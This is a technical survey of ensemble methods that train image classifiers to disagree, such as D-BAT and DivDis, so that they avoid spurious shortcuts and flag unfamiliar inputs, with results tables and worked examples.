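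The researchers extended the two-part images of Shah and colleagues to four parts, a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph, each of which predicted the label. They trained 32 ordinary networks, and all of them used only the digit. On test images where only one of the other parts predicted the label, even the best network was right about half the time, no better than guessing. With the gradient penalty, the best of 32 networks reached 82% using the house numbers, 69% using the clothing and 61% using the photographs. Networks trained on images where only the tested part predicted the label reached 90%, 77% and 69%, so the penalty recovered most of the accuracy lost to the simplicity bias.

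A typical network in the collection was good at only one part, and more networks relied on the digits and clothing than on the other two parts. Teney and colleagues therefore do not recommend averaging in general. They aim to produce a varied collection from which someone picks one model using information from outside the training set, such as a few labelled examples from the new setting.

On real photographs the gains were smaller. In one test, networks learned to recognise activities from pictures taken in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock, and were tested on pictures of the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 networks improved from 64.9% to 67.1% accuracy, and the combined prediction of all 64 improved from 63.1% to 66.1%. A penalty on the size of the outputs, which does not compare networks, reached 67.0% and 65.2%, so little of the gain clearly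 came from diversity. On a test with paintings, the best network improved from 85.7% to 86.8%, but the combined prediction stayed at 84.6%. The paper did not test whether disagreement between the networks reveals unfamiliar inputs.

### Weights as large as the fit allows

Disagreement on invented inputs may not carry over to real ones. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, and their alternative turns weight decay around. Each member trains separately and minimises

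training loss − λ × average of log(weight²).

The second term makes the weights grow. After each batch, the method sets λ to 1 if the training loss is at or below a chosen threshold and to 0 if it is above, so growth pauses whenever the fit gets too poor. In the experiments on traffic images, the threshold was 25% above the validation loss of an ordinary ensemble.

In the two-weight example, the second weight never affects the loss, so it moves further from zero whenever λ is 1. Each member's second weight becomes large and keeps the sign it started with. Members that started with opposite signs therefore disagree strongly on the input (0, 1), where weight decay would have made them all predict 0. But no observation limits the growth, so the amount of disagreement depends on how long training lasts.

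For linear models, the paper derives the variance of each weight across members under simplifying assumptions about how the trained weights are distributed. It is

c/s² − θ², or 0 if that is negative,

where s² is the feature's average squared value in the training data, θ is the best-fitting weight, and c grows with the loss that the engineer accepts. If θ is 0 and c is 0.01, a feature with s² = 1 gets a variance of 0.01, and a feature with s² = 0.01 gets a variance of 1. The members thus disagree most on inputs with a large value in a feature that hardly varied during training. A cow on a beach may not have one, since both cows and sand were common in the training pictures.

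The researchers compared several methods on counting vehicles in traffic camera pictures. The unfamiliar pictures came from new cameras, showed a bus blocking much of the view, or were taken through a lens with water drops on it. The table gives each method's negative log-likelihood on these unfamiliar pictures, averaged over five runs.

| Ensemble | New cameras | Bus | Water drops |
|---|---|---|---|
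| Ordinary | 6.04 | 3.66 | 2.25 |
| Anchored | 6.03 | 3.86 | 2.25 |
| Random inputs (Jain and colleagues) | 6.24 | 3.66 | 2.32 |
| Repulsion in weights | 5.05 | 3.67 | 2.22 |
| Large weights | 3.64 | 2.99 | 2.33 |

Large weights helped a good deal with new cameras and buses but not with water drops, and the score on familiar pictures worsened by 0.02 to 0.17. The random inputs used by Jain's group did not help in this independent test. The scores don't show whether the vehicle counts became more accurate or only the uncertainty estimates did.

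For classification, the method failed at first. Classifiers usually convert their raw outputs into probabilities with a softmax function, which turns large outputs into confident predictions, so larger weights made the members more certain on unfamiliar inputs. De Mathelin and colleagues removed the softmax and trained with squared error. Their ensemble, trained on Fashion MNIST, then recognised digits as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.974, against 0.627 for an ordinary ensemble. An ensemble with squared error but no weight growth scored 0.930, so most of the improvement came from the change of loss. The ordinary ensemble's score is also surprisingly low, since D'Angelo and Fortuin's ordinary ensemble scored 0.958 on the same two data sets. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, large weights raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.909 to 0.926 but lowered it for the more similar CIFAR-100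 photographs from 0.864 to 0.827.

*probly* (2026), a software library and benchmark that includes this method, describes the method's performance as collapsing on unfamiliar inputs, which makes those inputs easy to detect. This is useful to an engineer who will discard such inputs, but not to one who needs an answer for them.

*Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) replaces the separate members of its predecessor with a single network that learns a spread around each weight. Training minimises the average loss minus λ times the entropy of the weights, so each weight varies as widely as it can while the network still fits the training data. The method ranked among the top three in every configuration of a detection benchmark with more than thirty competitors.

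The same paper explains why the strength of such terms is hard to choose. On a simple curve, four methods gave almost the same uncertainty near the training data, so they would score similarly on held-out examples, but their uncertainty elsewhere was very different. As with the choice of anchors, held-out data can't show how much disagreement is right elsewhere, though it can show when a disagreement term has begun to harm the fit.

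## How are models trained to disagree on unlabelled data?

Engineers often have examples of the inputs their model will receive but not the correct answers. A hospital adopting a tumour classifier built elsewhere has plenty of its own tissue images, even if no pathologist has labelled them. In 2022 two groups proposed using such unlabelled data to make ensemble members differ. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues introduced D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training) in *Agree to Disagree*, and Lee and colleagues introduced DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate"). Both papers appeared at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations.

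Both methods train members to give correct answers on the labelled examples and to differ from one another on the unlabelled set. If the unlabelled set includes some cows on sand, a member that has learned the landscape rule labels those pictures "camel". Another member can disagree on those pictures and still fit the training set by learning to recognise the animals. This doesn't require anyone to label the new pictures.

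### Training one member at a time

D-BAT builds its ensemble in sequence. For two classes, the steps are:

1. Train the first member on the labelled data in the ordinary way, then keep it fixed.
2. Start a second member from new random weights.
3. Train the second member to minimise the average training loss + α × the average agreement penalty on the unlabelled set.
4. To add further members, repeat steps 2 and 3, averaging the penalty over all earlier members.

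The number α sets how strongly training favours disagreement. If the two members give class 1 probabilities of p₁ and p₂ on an unlabelled input, the agreement penalty there is

−ln [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ].

The expression in brackets is the chance that two labels differ when we draw one from each member's prediction. The table shows the penalty when the first member gives class 1 a probability of 0.9.

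| Second member's probability for class 1 | Chance of different labels | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

When the first member predicts a probability of 0.9, the D-BAT penalty is more than three times as large if the second member predicts 0.5 as it is if the second predicts 0.1. Training therefore pushes the second member to predict the opposite confidently rather than stay undecided. The ensemble still becomes uncertain, because 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5. If the first member predicts 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the second member predicts. D-BAT therefore creates disagreement mainly where the first member is confident, which is also where a shared error in an ordinary ensemble is most likely to go unnoticed.

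With more than two classes, D-BAT treats the class the new member rates most probable as class 1 and groups all the others together. If that class is "camel", the penalty is high when earlier members also give "camel" a high probability.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training all the members at once. They found this unstable, and on a simple example it produced two rules, both more complicated than necessary. Sequential training keeps the simple rule that ordinary training would have found, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which features are spurious, and the simple rule may be correct.

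The best value of α ranged from 1 down to 0.000001. Large networks needed small values because they can more easily disagree in artificial ways. Small values also worked better when the unlabelled inputs resembled the training data, because the first member is mostly right on such inputs and strong pressure to disagree would make the second member wrong.

The researchers also tried replacing the unlabelled set with training inputs, each altered slightly to increase disagreement as much as possible. This worked for points on a plane but not for images, because a tiny, meaningless change to an image is often enough to change a deep network's answer.

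### Why disagreement could bound the error

D-BAT also has a theoretical motivation. Consider all the functions that fit the training data as well as possible, and assume that at least one of them is also correct on the new data. The first member's error on the new data is then the share of inputs on which it differs from that correct function. Since the correct function is one of those that fit the training data,

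first member's error on the new data ≤ its largest disagreement with any function that fits the training data.

Measuring the right-hand side requires no labels. Suppose three other functions fit the training data and differ from the landscape rule on 10%, 30% and 50% of the unlabelled pictures. If one of the three is correct, the landscape rule is wrong on at most 50% of the pictures. D-BAT tries to find the function with the largest disagreement by training a second member to fit the labels and contradict the first on the unlabelled data. An older theory of learning across domains uses a similar maximum, but its bound is generally looser because it includes functions that do not fit the training data.

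The bound fails if no function that fits the training data is correct on the new data. This could happen if two hospitals use different criteria for a tumour, or if the network is too small to represent a rule that works at both. The bound can also fail if training doesn't find the largest disagreement. In the example above, the estimate would be too low if training found the function that differs on 30% of the pictures but the one that differs on 50% was correct.

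A very flexible network may instead be able to fit every training example and contradict the first member on every unlabelled input, perhaps by detecting which data set a picture came from. The bound is then 100%, which holds trivially for any classifier. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT doesn't produce members that use different features when telling the two data sets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

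### When opposition leads to a new feature

Theorem 3.1 in the D-BAT paper describes a case where the method is certain to find a second feature. Each input has a colour and a shape, both coded as 0 or 1. In the training data, the colour and the shape always match the label. The first member has learned to use only the colour. The unlabelled set contains, in equal numbers, the two combinations of colour and shape that never occur in training.

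| Colour | Shape | Data set | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Training | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Training | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Unlabelled | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Unlabelled | 0 | 1 |

The labels determine the second member's answers in the first two rows, and the agreement penalty determines them in the last two. Its answer matches the shape in all four rows, so it has learned to use the shape and ignore the colour.

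The proof depends on unlabelled inputs that combine the features in new ways. If the unlabelled set contained only the combinations in the first two rows, the second member could not disagree with the first without getting training examples wrong. Even a large collection of new photographs would not help if it showed only cows on grass and camels on sand.

The theorem also does not show which member is correct. If the label really depends on the colour, D-BAT starts with a correct member and adds an incorrect one.

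With more than two features, a second member that contradicts the first on every unlabelled input may not learn to rely on any single feature. Suppose that each input has a shape, a colour and a texture, each coded 0 or 1, that all three match in training, and that the unlabelled set contains the six other combinations. If the first member predicts from colour, then for inputs with shape 1 and texture 0, the second member predicts 1 when the colour is 0 and 0 when the colour is 1. Its predictions therefore still depend on colour.

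### Training for independence

DivDis avoids complete opposition by making the members' answers statistically independent. Its members are heads on one shared network, and they all train at the same time. The method minimises the sum of three terms:

- the cross-entropy of every head on the labelled examples
- λ₁ × the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads on the unlabelled inputs
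- λ₂ × a penalty on each head whose overall shares of predicted classes differ from the expected shares

Mutual information here measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's over a whole batch of inputs. The measure of disagreement with the same name compares members on a single input, and it is high when they confidently differ. For two heads in DivDis, the formula is

Σ P(a, b) × ln [ P(a, b) / (P₁(a) × P₂(b)) ],

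where the sum runs over all pairs of classes a and b. P(a, b) is the average, over the batch, of one head's probability for a multiplied by the other's for b. P₁(a) and P₂(b) are each head's average probabilities for those classes. If the heads are independent, P(a, b) equals P₁(a) × P₂(b) and the mutual information is 0.

The next table compares the two methods. Each head gives a probability of 0.9 to "cow" on half the pictures and to "camel" on the other half.

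| Relation between two heads | Pictures with the same label | D-BAT penalty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 100% | 1.71 | 0.22 |
| Independent | 50% | 0.96 | 0 |
| Exact opposites | 0% | 0.20 | 0.22 |

D-BAT's penalty is lowest when two models give exactly opposite answers. DivDis penalises exact opposites as much as exact copies, because in both cases one head's answers predict the other's. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because a head that reverses every answer of a classifier based on the landscape still uses only the landscape.

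Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information is the wrong measure, and the example with colours and shapes supports them. The shape rule is the opposite of the colour rule on the two unlabelled combinations, so DivDis would penalise the pair of rules that D-BAT finds. But if the unlabelled set contained all four combinations equally often, the two rules would agree on half of them and have a mutual information of 0. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that each method works best with a different kind of unlabelled set and that both depend heavily on the network's design.

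Pagliardini et al. also point out that D-BAT can compute its penalty for each input separately, while estimating mutual information takes a large batch. However, adding a head to DivDis takes little extra compute, whereas each new D-BAT member is another full network.

DivDis needs the penalty on class shares because a head that predicts "cow" for every unlabelled picture has a mutual information of 0 with any other head. If the expected shares are half cows and half camels, that head has a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. But the penalty does not rule out a head that gives "cow" a probability of 0.5 on every unlabelled picture, because its average shares are right and it has no mutual information with the others. DivDis therefore doesn't discourage uncertain predictions the way D-BAT does.

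In a test with points on a plane, two DivDis heads first learned nearly the same simple rule. After about 100 training steps, the mutual information began to fall and the heads moved towards different rules that both fitted the labels.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

Once the heads differ, someone has to decide which one to use. Averaging a landscape rule and an animal rule would leave the ensemble undecided about a cow on sand. DivDis therefore chooses a single head in four steps:

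1. Compute every head's predictions on the unlabelled set.
2. Rank the inputs by the total distance between the heads' predictions.
3. Ask a person to label the inputs at the top of the ranking.
4. Keep the head with the highest accuracy on those inputs.

Lee and colleagues usually asked for 16 labels. For images that joined a digit and a vehicle, like those Shah and colleagues used, one label was enough to choose between two heads. Randomly chosen images required up to 32 labels because the heads agreed on many of them, but people can label random images before training.

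The paper also gives a bound for random labels. To choose the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2 × ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points, 36 labels give a 95% chance of success. If the difference is 10 points, the bound rises to 877. It rises slowly with the number of heads, so 20 heads that include a clear winner by 50 points need only 54.

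People can sometimes choose the right head without labels from the new setting. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer, to the joined images. They found that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knows that the label should depend on the vehicle could choose the right head by looking at the highlights on a single training image.

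### What D-BAT achieved

Pagliardini and colleagues tested ensembles of two models on six image data sets. In three of the data sets, an easy feature and a hard one both predicted the label perfectly during training, but only the hard one did during testing. In one of these, the easy feature was a digit's colour and the hard one was its shape. In the other two, the easy feature was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the hard one was a piece of clothing in one data set and a vehicle in the other.

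The other three data sets are closer to real uses. For Waterbirds, researchers pasted pictures of land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures and half the test pictures. Office-Home tests whether a classifier trained on product pictures and clip art of 65 kinds of object can recognise the same kinds in ordinary photographs. In Camelyon17, a classifier looks for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

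The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary network followed by that of the better D-BAT member.

| Data set | Unlabelled set from the test source | Unlabelled set from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% → 88.7% | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% → 51.1% | 51.7% → 51.7% |
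| Camelyon17 | 80.3% → 93.1% | 80.3% → 88.8% |

The ordinary networks learned almost nothing about the hard feature in the first three tests. Guessing would give 10% for the ten coloured digits (20% in the second column, which uses only five digits) and 50% for the two-part images. D-BAT therefore overcame a strong simplicity bias, but its results depended on the choice of unlabelled images. In the vehicle test, accuracy was 73.3% when the unlabelled images contained cars and trucks, and 58.0% when they contained things like frogs and cats instead.

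The most useful result for practice is on Camelyon17, where accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points even when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images. On Office-Home, the differences for single networks were within the variation between runs.

The researchers chose the better member using labelled validation images from outside the training source, so all these figures depend on those labels. For Camelyon17, the validation images came from a different hospital than the test images, but for the other five data sets they came from the same source as the test images. The figures therefore show that the ensemble contained a good member and that labels could identify it. Averaging the two members gave 91.9% and 85.9% on Camelyon17, slightly below the better member in both cases.

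The same paper tested whether D-BAT makes ensembles less confident on unfamiliar images. Ensembles of four models learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and D-BAT used the other five as its unlabelled set. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other classes, ordinary ensembles often gave one class a probability above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's highest probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes fell from 92% to 91.2%. The confidence comparison covers only unfamiliar photographs, so it doesn't show how much confidence also dropped on familiar ones.

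In another experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues trained two-model ensembles to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 and tested them on blends of the two digits, including exaggerated blends that went beyond either digit. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the midpoint between the digits. The D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about the exaggerated images, although their level of uncertainty varied greatly between runs. They attribute this variation to the many ways two models can disagree.

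### What DivDis achieved

Lee and colleagues focused on worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup of test data where it does worst. For the images of birds on backgrounds, the subgroups are the four combinations of bird type and background. A classifier that relies on the background can have good average accuracy and still misclassify almost every water bird on land.

One test of DivDis used a version of the Waterbirds training set without any pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The unlabelled set still contained mismatches. DivDis with two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to choose the better of two ordinary networks gave only 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ. The gradient penalty of Teney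 and colleagues gave 33.4%, but with only two networks instead of the dozens they had used.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on six data sets in which a spurious feature predicted every training label. Group DRO concentrates training on the subgroup with the highest loss. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the sentence task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

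| Label and spurious feature | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: open mouth and lipstick | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractiveness and smile | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair and high cheekbones | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy make-up and big lips | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Sentence relation and negative words | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did better in five of the six cases, often by a wide margin. But Group DRO needs some exceptions to the pattern in the training data to work well, and here there were none. DivDis also had unlabelled inputs that broke the pattern. For wavy hair, even an ordinary network reached 71.9%, so forcing the heads to disagree seems to have made the result worse.

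Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that train on labelled target images. On the birds and on CelebA, DivDis had a higher worst-group accuracy with four labels than either method had with 128. DivDis needs fewer labels because it uses them only to choose between two existing rules.

The results were less favourable on the original data sets, where the spurious feature has exceptions. The main competing method there was JTT ("just train twice"), which trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The researchers tuned each method's settings twice, once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy.

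| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

On CelebA, where the label was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender, JTT reached 81.1% and DivDis 55.0%. But engineers could tune JTT this well only if they knew the gender of the people in the validation photographs, which let them measure accuracy on each subgroup. Without this information, JTT fell to 40.6%. DivDis was much less sensitive to the tuning method, and on both data sets its accuracy on held-out examples from the training source was also a fairly good guide for choosing its settings.

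The exceptions may explain the poor result on CelebA. DivDis is designed for data that several rules fit equally well, and Lee and colleagues warn that its heads won't become diverse if only one function can reach a low training loss. Exceptions in the training set make a purely spurious rule fit less well. But Waterbirds has exceptions too, so they can't be the whole explanation.

On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also use unlabelled images. D-BAT reached 88.8% when it used the unlabelled validation images, as DivDis did. The difference between DivDis and D-BAT is within the variation between runs.

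DivDis helped only slightly with a shortcut that arose naturally in medical data. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the tube that doctors use to treat it, and a classifier can learn to look for the tube. For patients without a tube, who still need a diagnosis, DivDis raised the AUROC for detecting the condition from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers had chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a tube, which required knowing about the shortcut beforehand.

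### Later versions

Researchers have since tried to do without a real unlabelled set. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make artificial pictures on which members must disagree. The hope is that the generator will recombine features that always occur together in the training set. The paper reports that this approach produces about as much useful diversity as methods that rely on additional data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) trained ensembles of 100 networks this way on simple coloured shapes and on photographs of faces. Rubinstein and colleagues instead used hard training examples, with a disagreement penalty taken from D-BAT.

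D-BAT favours disagreement on every unlabelled input, even one that all members should label correctly, such as a cow on grass. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes letting members agree on some of these inputs.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author with DivDis, revises the step that chooses a head. It keeps all the heads and weights each in proportion to e⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of mistakes the head makes on a few labelled examples. If one head makes no mistakes and another makes two, their weights are about 88% and 12%. An unlucky label therefore reduces a good head's influence without removing it.

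This newer method keeps the heads different by using random prior functions like those of Osband and colleagues, rather than by training the heads to disagree on unlabelled data. On four data sets with real changes between training and test, including satellite images and wildlife camera pictures, the new weights did no better than a plain average. The researchers suspect that none of the heads had learned the behaviour those tests required, in which case no choice of weights could have produced it.

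## When does forced disagreement find the right rule, and when an arbitrary one?

Choosing among members, or weighting them, helps only if at least one has learned the right rule. A second member can differ from the landscape rule in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with cows or camels. Benoit and colleagues studied which rules D-BAT and DivDis find. They assumed an oracle that always picks the best member, so their scores are roughly the highest that any method of choosing could achieve. A low score means that no member had learned the right rule.

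### How often the shortcut works on the unlabelled set

The spurious ratio is the fraction of examples in a data set that a rule based on a spurious feature, such as the landscape in a picture, labels correctly. On the training data it is 1 or close to 1. In a task with two balanced classes, a ratio of 0.5 means that the landscape carries no information about the animal, and a ratio of 0 means that the landscape rule is always wrong. If the ratio is also 1 on the unlabelled set, the landscape rule and the animal rule give the same answers there, so no disagreement term can separate them.

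Benoit and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows how the ratio determines which rule each method finds. The inputs are points in a square. The true label is 1 in the right half and 0 in the left half, but the labelled examples come only from the lower-right and upper-left quarters. A spurious rule that gives 1 in the lower half and 0 in the upper half therefore fits them perfectly.

| Quarter | True label | Spurious rule | Labelled examples |
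|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lower right | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | No |
| Lower left | 0 | 1 | No |

Each member's decision boundary is a straight line through the centre of the square, with one class on each side. The first member has learned the spurious rule, whose boundary is horizontal. The second member then trains with either the D-BAT penalty or the DivDis penalty.

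Suppose first that the unlabelled points come only from the upper right and lower left, so the spurious ratio is 0. D-BAT rewards the second member for contradicting the first on all of them. Among lines that fit the labelled examples, only the vertical one does this, so D-BAT finds the true rule. DivDis trains the two members to give independent answers, which here means agreeing on half the points. The diagonal line meets this condition because it cuts both unlabelled quarters in half. It fits every labelled example but classifies only 75% of the whole square correctly.

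If the unlabelled points come from all four quarters, the ratio is 0.5. The true rule agrees with the spurious rule on exactly half of them, so DivDis finds it. D-BAT still rewards the second member for contradicting the first on every unlabelled point, including those in the two quarters where the first is right. The second member therefore learns the inverse of the spurious rule and gets every labelled example wrong.

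Between these cases, the DivDis line turns gradually from diagonal to vertical. At a ratio of 0.25, it is at about 56 degrees and classifies about 83% of the square correctly. The D-BAT proof assumes that members answer with complete certainty, which makes the penalty for agreeing on even one point infinite. With ordinary probabilities, D-BAT's line turns gradually away from the true rule as the ratio rises.

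The proposition explains why the inventors of the two methods disagreed about mutual information, though each group was right about its own unlabelled set. Lee and colleagues drew their unlabelled points from all four quarters. Pagliardini and colleagues ran nearly the same test with unlabelled points from only the two quarters without labels, and found that minimising mutual information selects the wrong, diagonal line.

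The proof covers a version of DivDis that trains one member at a time, as D-BAT does. When Benoit's group trained the DivDis heads together, as in the original method, the heads also found the true rule at a ratio of 0.5 and missed it at 0. The sequential methods showed the same pattern when small neural networks replaced the straight lines.

### The same test on images

Benoit and colleagues varied the ratio in the images that join a digit to a vehicle by changing how often the two matched in the unlabelled set. They then measured accuracy on new images where the digit was random. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points at other ratios, and both fell to chance accuracy as the ratio approached 1. Images that joined a digit to a piece of clothing showed the same trend. Neither adding members nor tuning the strength of the disagreement term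 for each ratio made up for the wrong unlabelled set.

The effect was much weaker on celebrity photographs, where the label was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis, one member at a time | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method did best at the ratio the theory predicts, but the first two columns differ by less than two points, and DivDis matched D-BAT even at a ratio of 0. The large loss came when the unlabelled photographs repeated the pattern in the training data. On data like these, an unlabelled set without exceptions to that pattern is a bigger risk than choosing the wrong penalty.

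D-BAT can also succeed at a ratio of 0.5. In Pagliardini and colleagues' test with digits and clothing, the unlabelled images came from a source where the digit was random, and the better ensemble member still reached 94.8% accuracy.

Benoit's group suggests estimating the ratio and mixing the two penalties to suit it, or collecting unlabelled data with a ratio that suits the method. Both require someone to label at least a sample of the new inputs, because the ratio depends on their correct labels and on which shortcut the first member took. If an engineer labels 40 new pictures and the first member is right about 20 of them, the ratio is probably near 0.5. But the engineer could also use those 40 labels to choose a member, or for ordinary training.

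### Diversity without accuracy

A straight line through a fixed point can vary only in its angle. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on the points in the square, the heads spread over the whole range of lines that fit the labelled examples, so some were bound to be close to the true rule. But a large neural network can fit the training data and still give almost any combination of answers elsewhere, and with two classes, just 20 unlabelled inputs allow more than a million combinations.

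Proposition 2 shows how little diversity guarantees in that case. Take four unlabelled inputs whose true labels are all 1, so that the right rule answers 1111. Seven other rules answer

1010, 1100, 1001, 0101, 0011, 0110 and 0000.

Any two of these seven rules agree on at most two of the four inputs, so the set is as diverse as either method requires. But six of the rules are right on two inputs and the seventh is right on none, so even an oracle choosing the best of the seven would score only 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

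For N inputs, the proposition gives 2N − 1 such rules. The proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2N strings of zeros and ones in which any two differ in at least half their positions. Such a code exists only for certain values of N, including every power of two. If the true labels are 1101 instead of 1111, flipping the third digit of every string turns 1111 into 1101 and leaves the number of differences between any two strings unchanged, so the argument works for any true labels. With 1,024 unlabelled inputs, an ensemble could have 2,047 members that all differ from one another on at least half the inputs, with none more accurate than guessing.

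Neither D-BAT's penalty nor DivDis's excludes members that learn arbitrary rules. Suppose the true labels of four inputs are 1001. The rules 1010 and 0101 contradict each other on every input, which is ideal for D-BAT. The rules 1010 and 1100 are exactly independent and each assign half the inputs to each class, which is ideal for DivDis. All three rules are right on half the inputs.

Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result when the number of classes is prime. With three classes and nine inputs, there are 26 rules that are each right on at most three inputs, and any two of them agree on at most three.

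These proofs show that bad ensembles exist, but not that training would produce them. They rule out the argument that an ensemble must include a good member because its members are diverse. If D-BAT and DivDis succeed with two members, something besides diversity must lead the second member to a useful rule, and the obvious candidate is the network's inductive bias.

### Orderly rules that are still wrong

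Benoit's group tested whether ensemble members' predictions are haphazard where the members disagree. They trained two new networks, with different starting weights, on one member's predictions as if these were correct labels, then measured how often the two networks agreed on unseen images. Haphazard labels have no pattern beyond the training data, so the two networks agree less. High agreement means that the labels fit the network's inductive bias.

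The CIFAR-10 task in the table divides the ten classes into two groups of five. Its accuracy is an average over all test images, while the Waterbirds column gives worst-group accuracy. All the networks started from random weights.

| Labelling | CIFAR-10: agreement | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Waterbirds: agreement | Waterbirds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
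| Random on new images | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT member | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis member | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The members had learned orderly rules, but the wrong ones. On Waterbirds, other networks learned these rules even more easily than the true labels, yet the members misclassified more than 70% of the pictures in their worst group. On CIFAR-10, the members did only slightly better than guessing. When the right rule is hard for a network to learn, forcing it away from one shortcut can simply lead it to another. The disagreement then reflects real patterns in the images, but the choice of patterns is arbitrary with respect to the task.

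Starting from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis, although the agreement score hardly changed, at 0.86 for both methods. The earlier training had presumably given the network features of birds that it could use as easily as features of the background.

### The network matters as much as the penalty

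Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on two data sets, Office-Home and Waterbirds. In Office-Home, the model must recognise objects in a new style of picture. In the version of Waterbirds they used, the background always matches the bird during training. The next table shows five of the combinations. ResNet-50 is a standard image network that builds up from local patterns, and a vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. Pretraining used ImageNet photographs, either with their labels or through tasks that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches or matching altered copies of the same picture.

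| Network and pretraining | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Waterbirds: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, altered copies | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Transformer, labels | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
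| Transformer, hidden patches | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |

The Waterbirds figures are again worst-group accuracy. For either method, switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 21 points. No network was best on both data sets. The transformer pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home, but on Waterbirds DivDis scored 22.7% with it, below an ordinary network of the same design. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which network would work best, since the transformer pretrained on hidden patches was the most accurate on ImageNet.

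In the same table, both methods more than doubled the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled data on Waterbirds, which no choice of network achieved without them. On Office-Home, D-BAT added at most about six points to any ordinary network, but the choice of network changed accuracy by tens of points.

Adding ensemble members did not close the gap between networks. Benoit's group took the second-best network for each method and data set and raised the number of members from two to five. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's best member stayed at 57.1%, because each added member scored only about 45%, while DivDis ranged from 48.4% to 51.7%. On Office-Home, scores changed by less than three points. DivDis did worse with 64 heads, and the researchers suspect this was because the disagreement term, averaged over all 2,016 pairs of heads, had become too hard to minimise.

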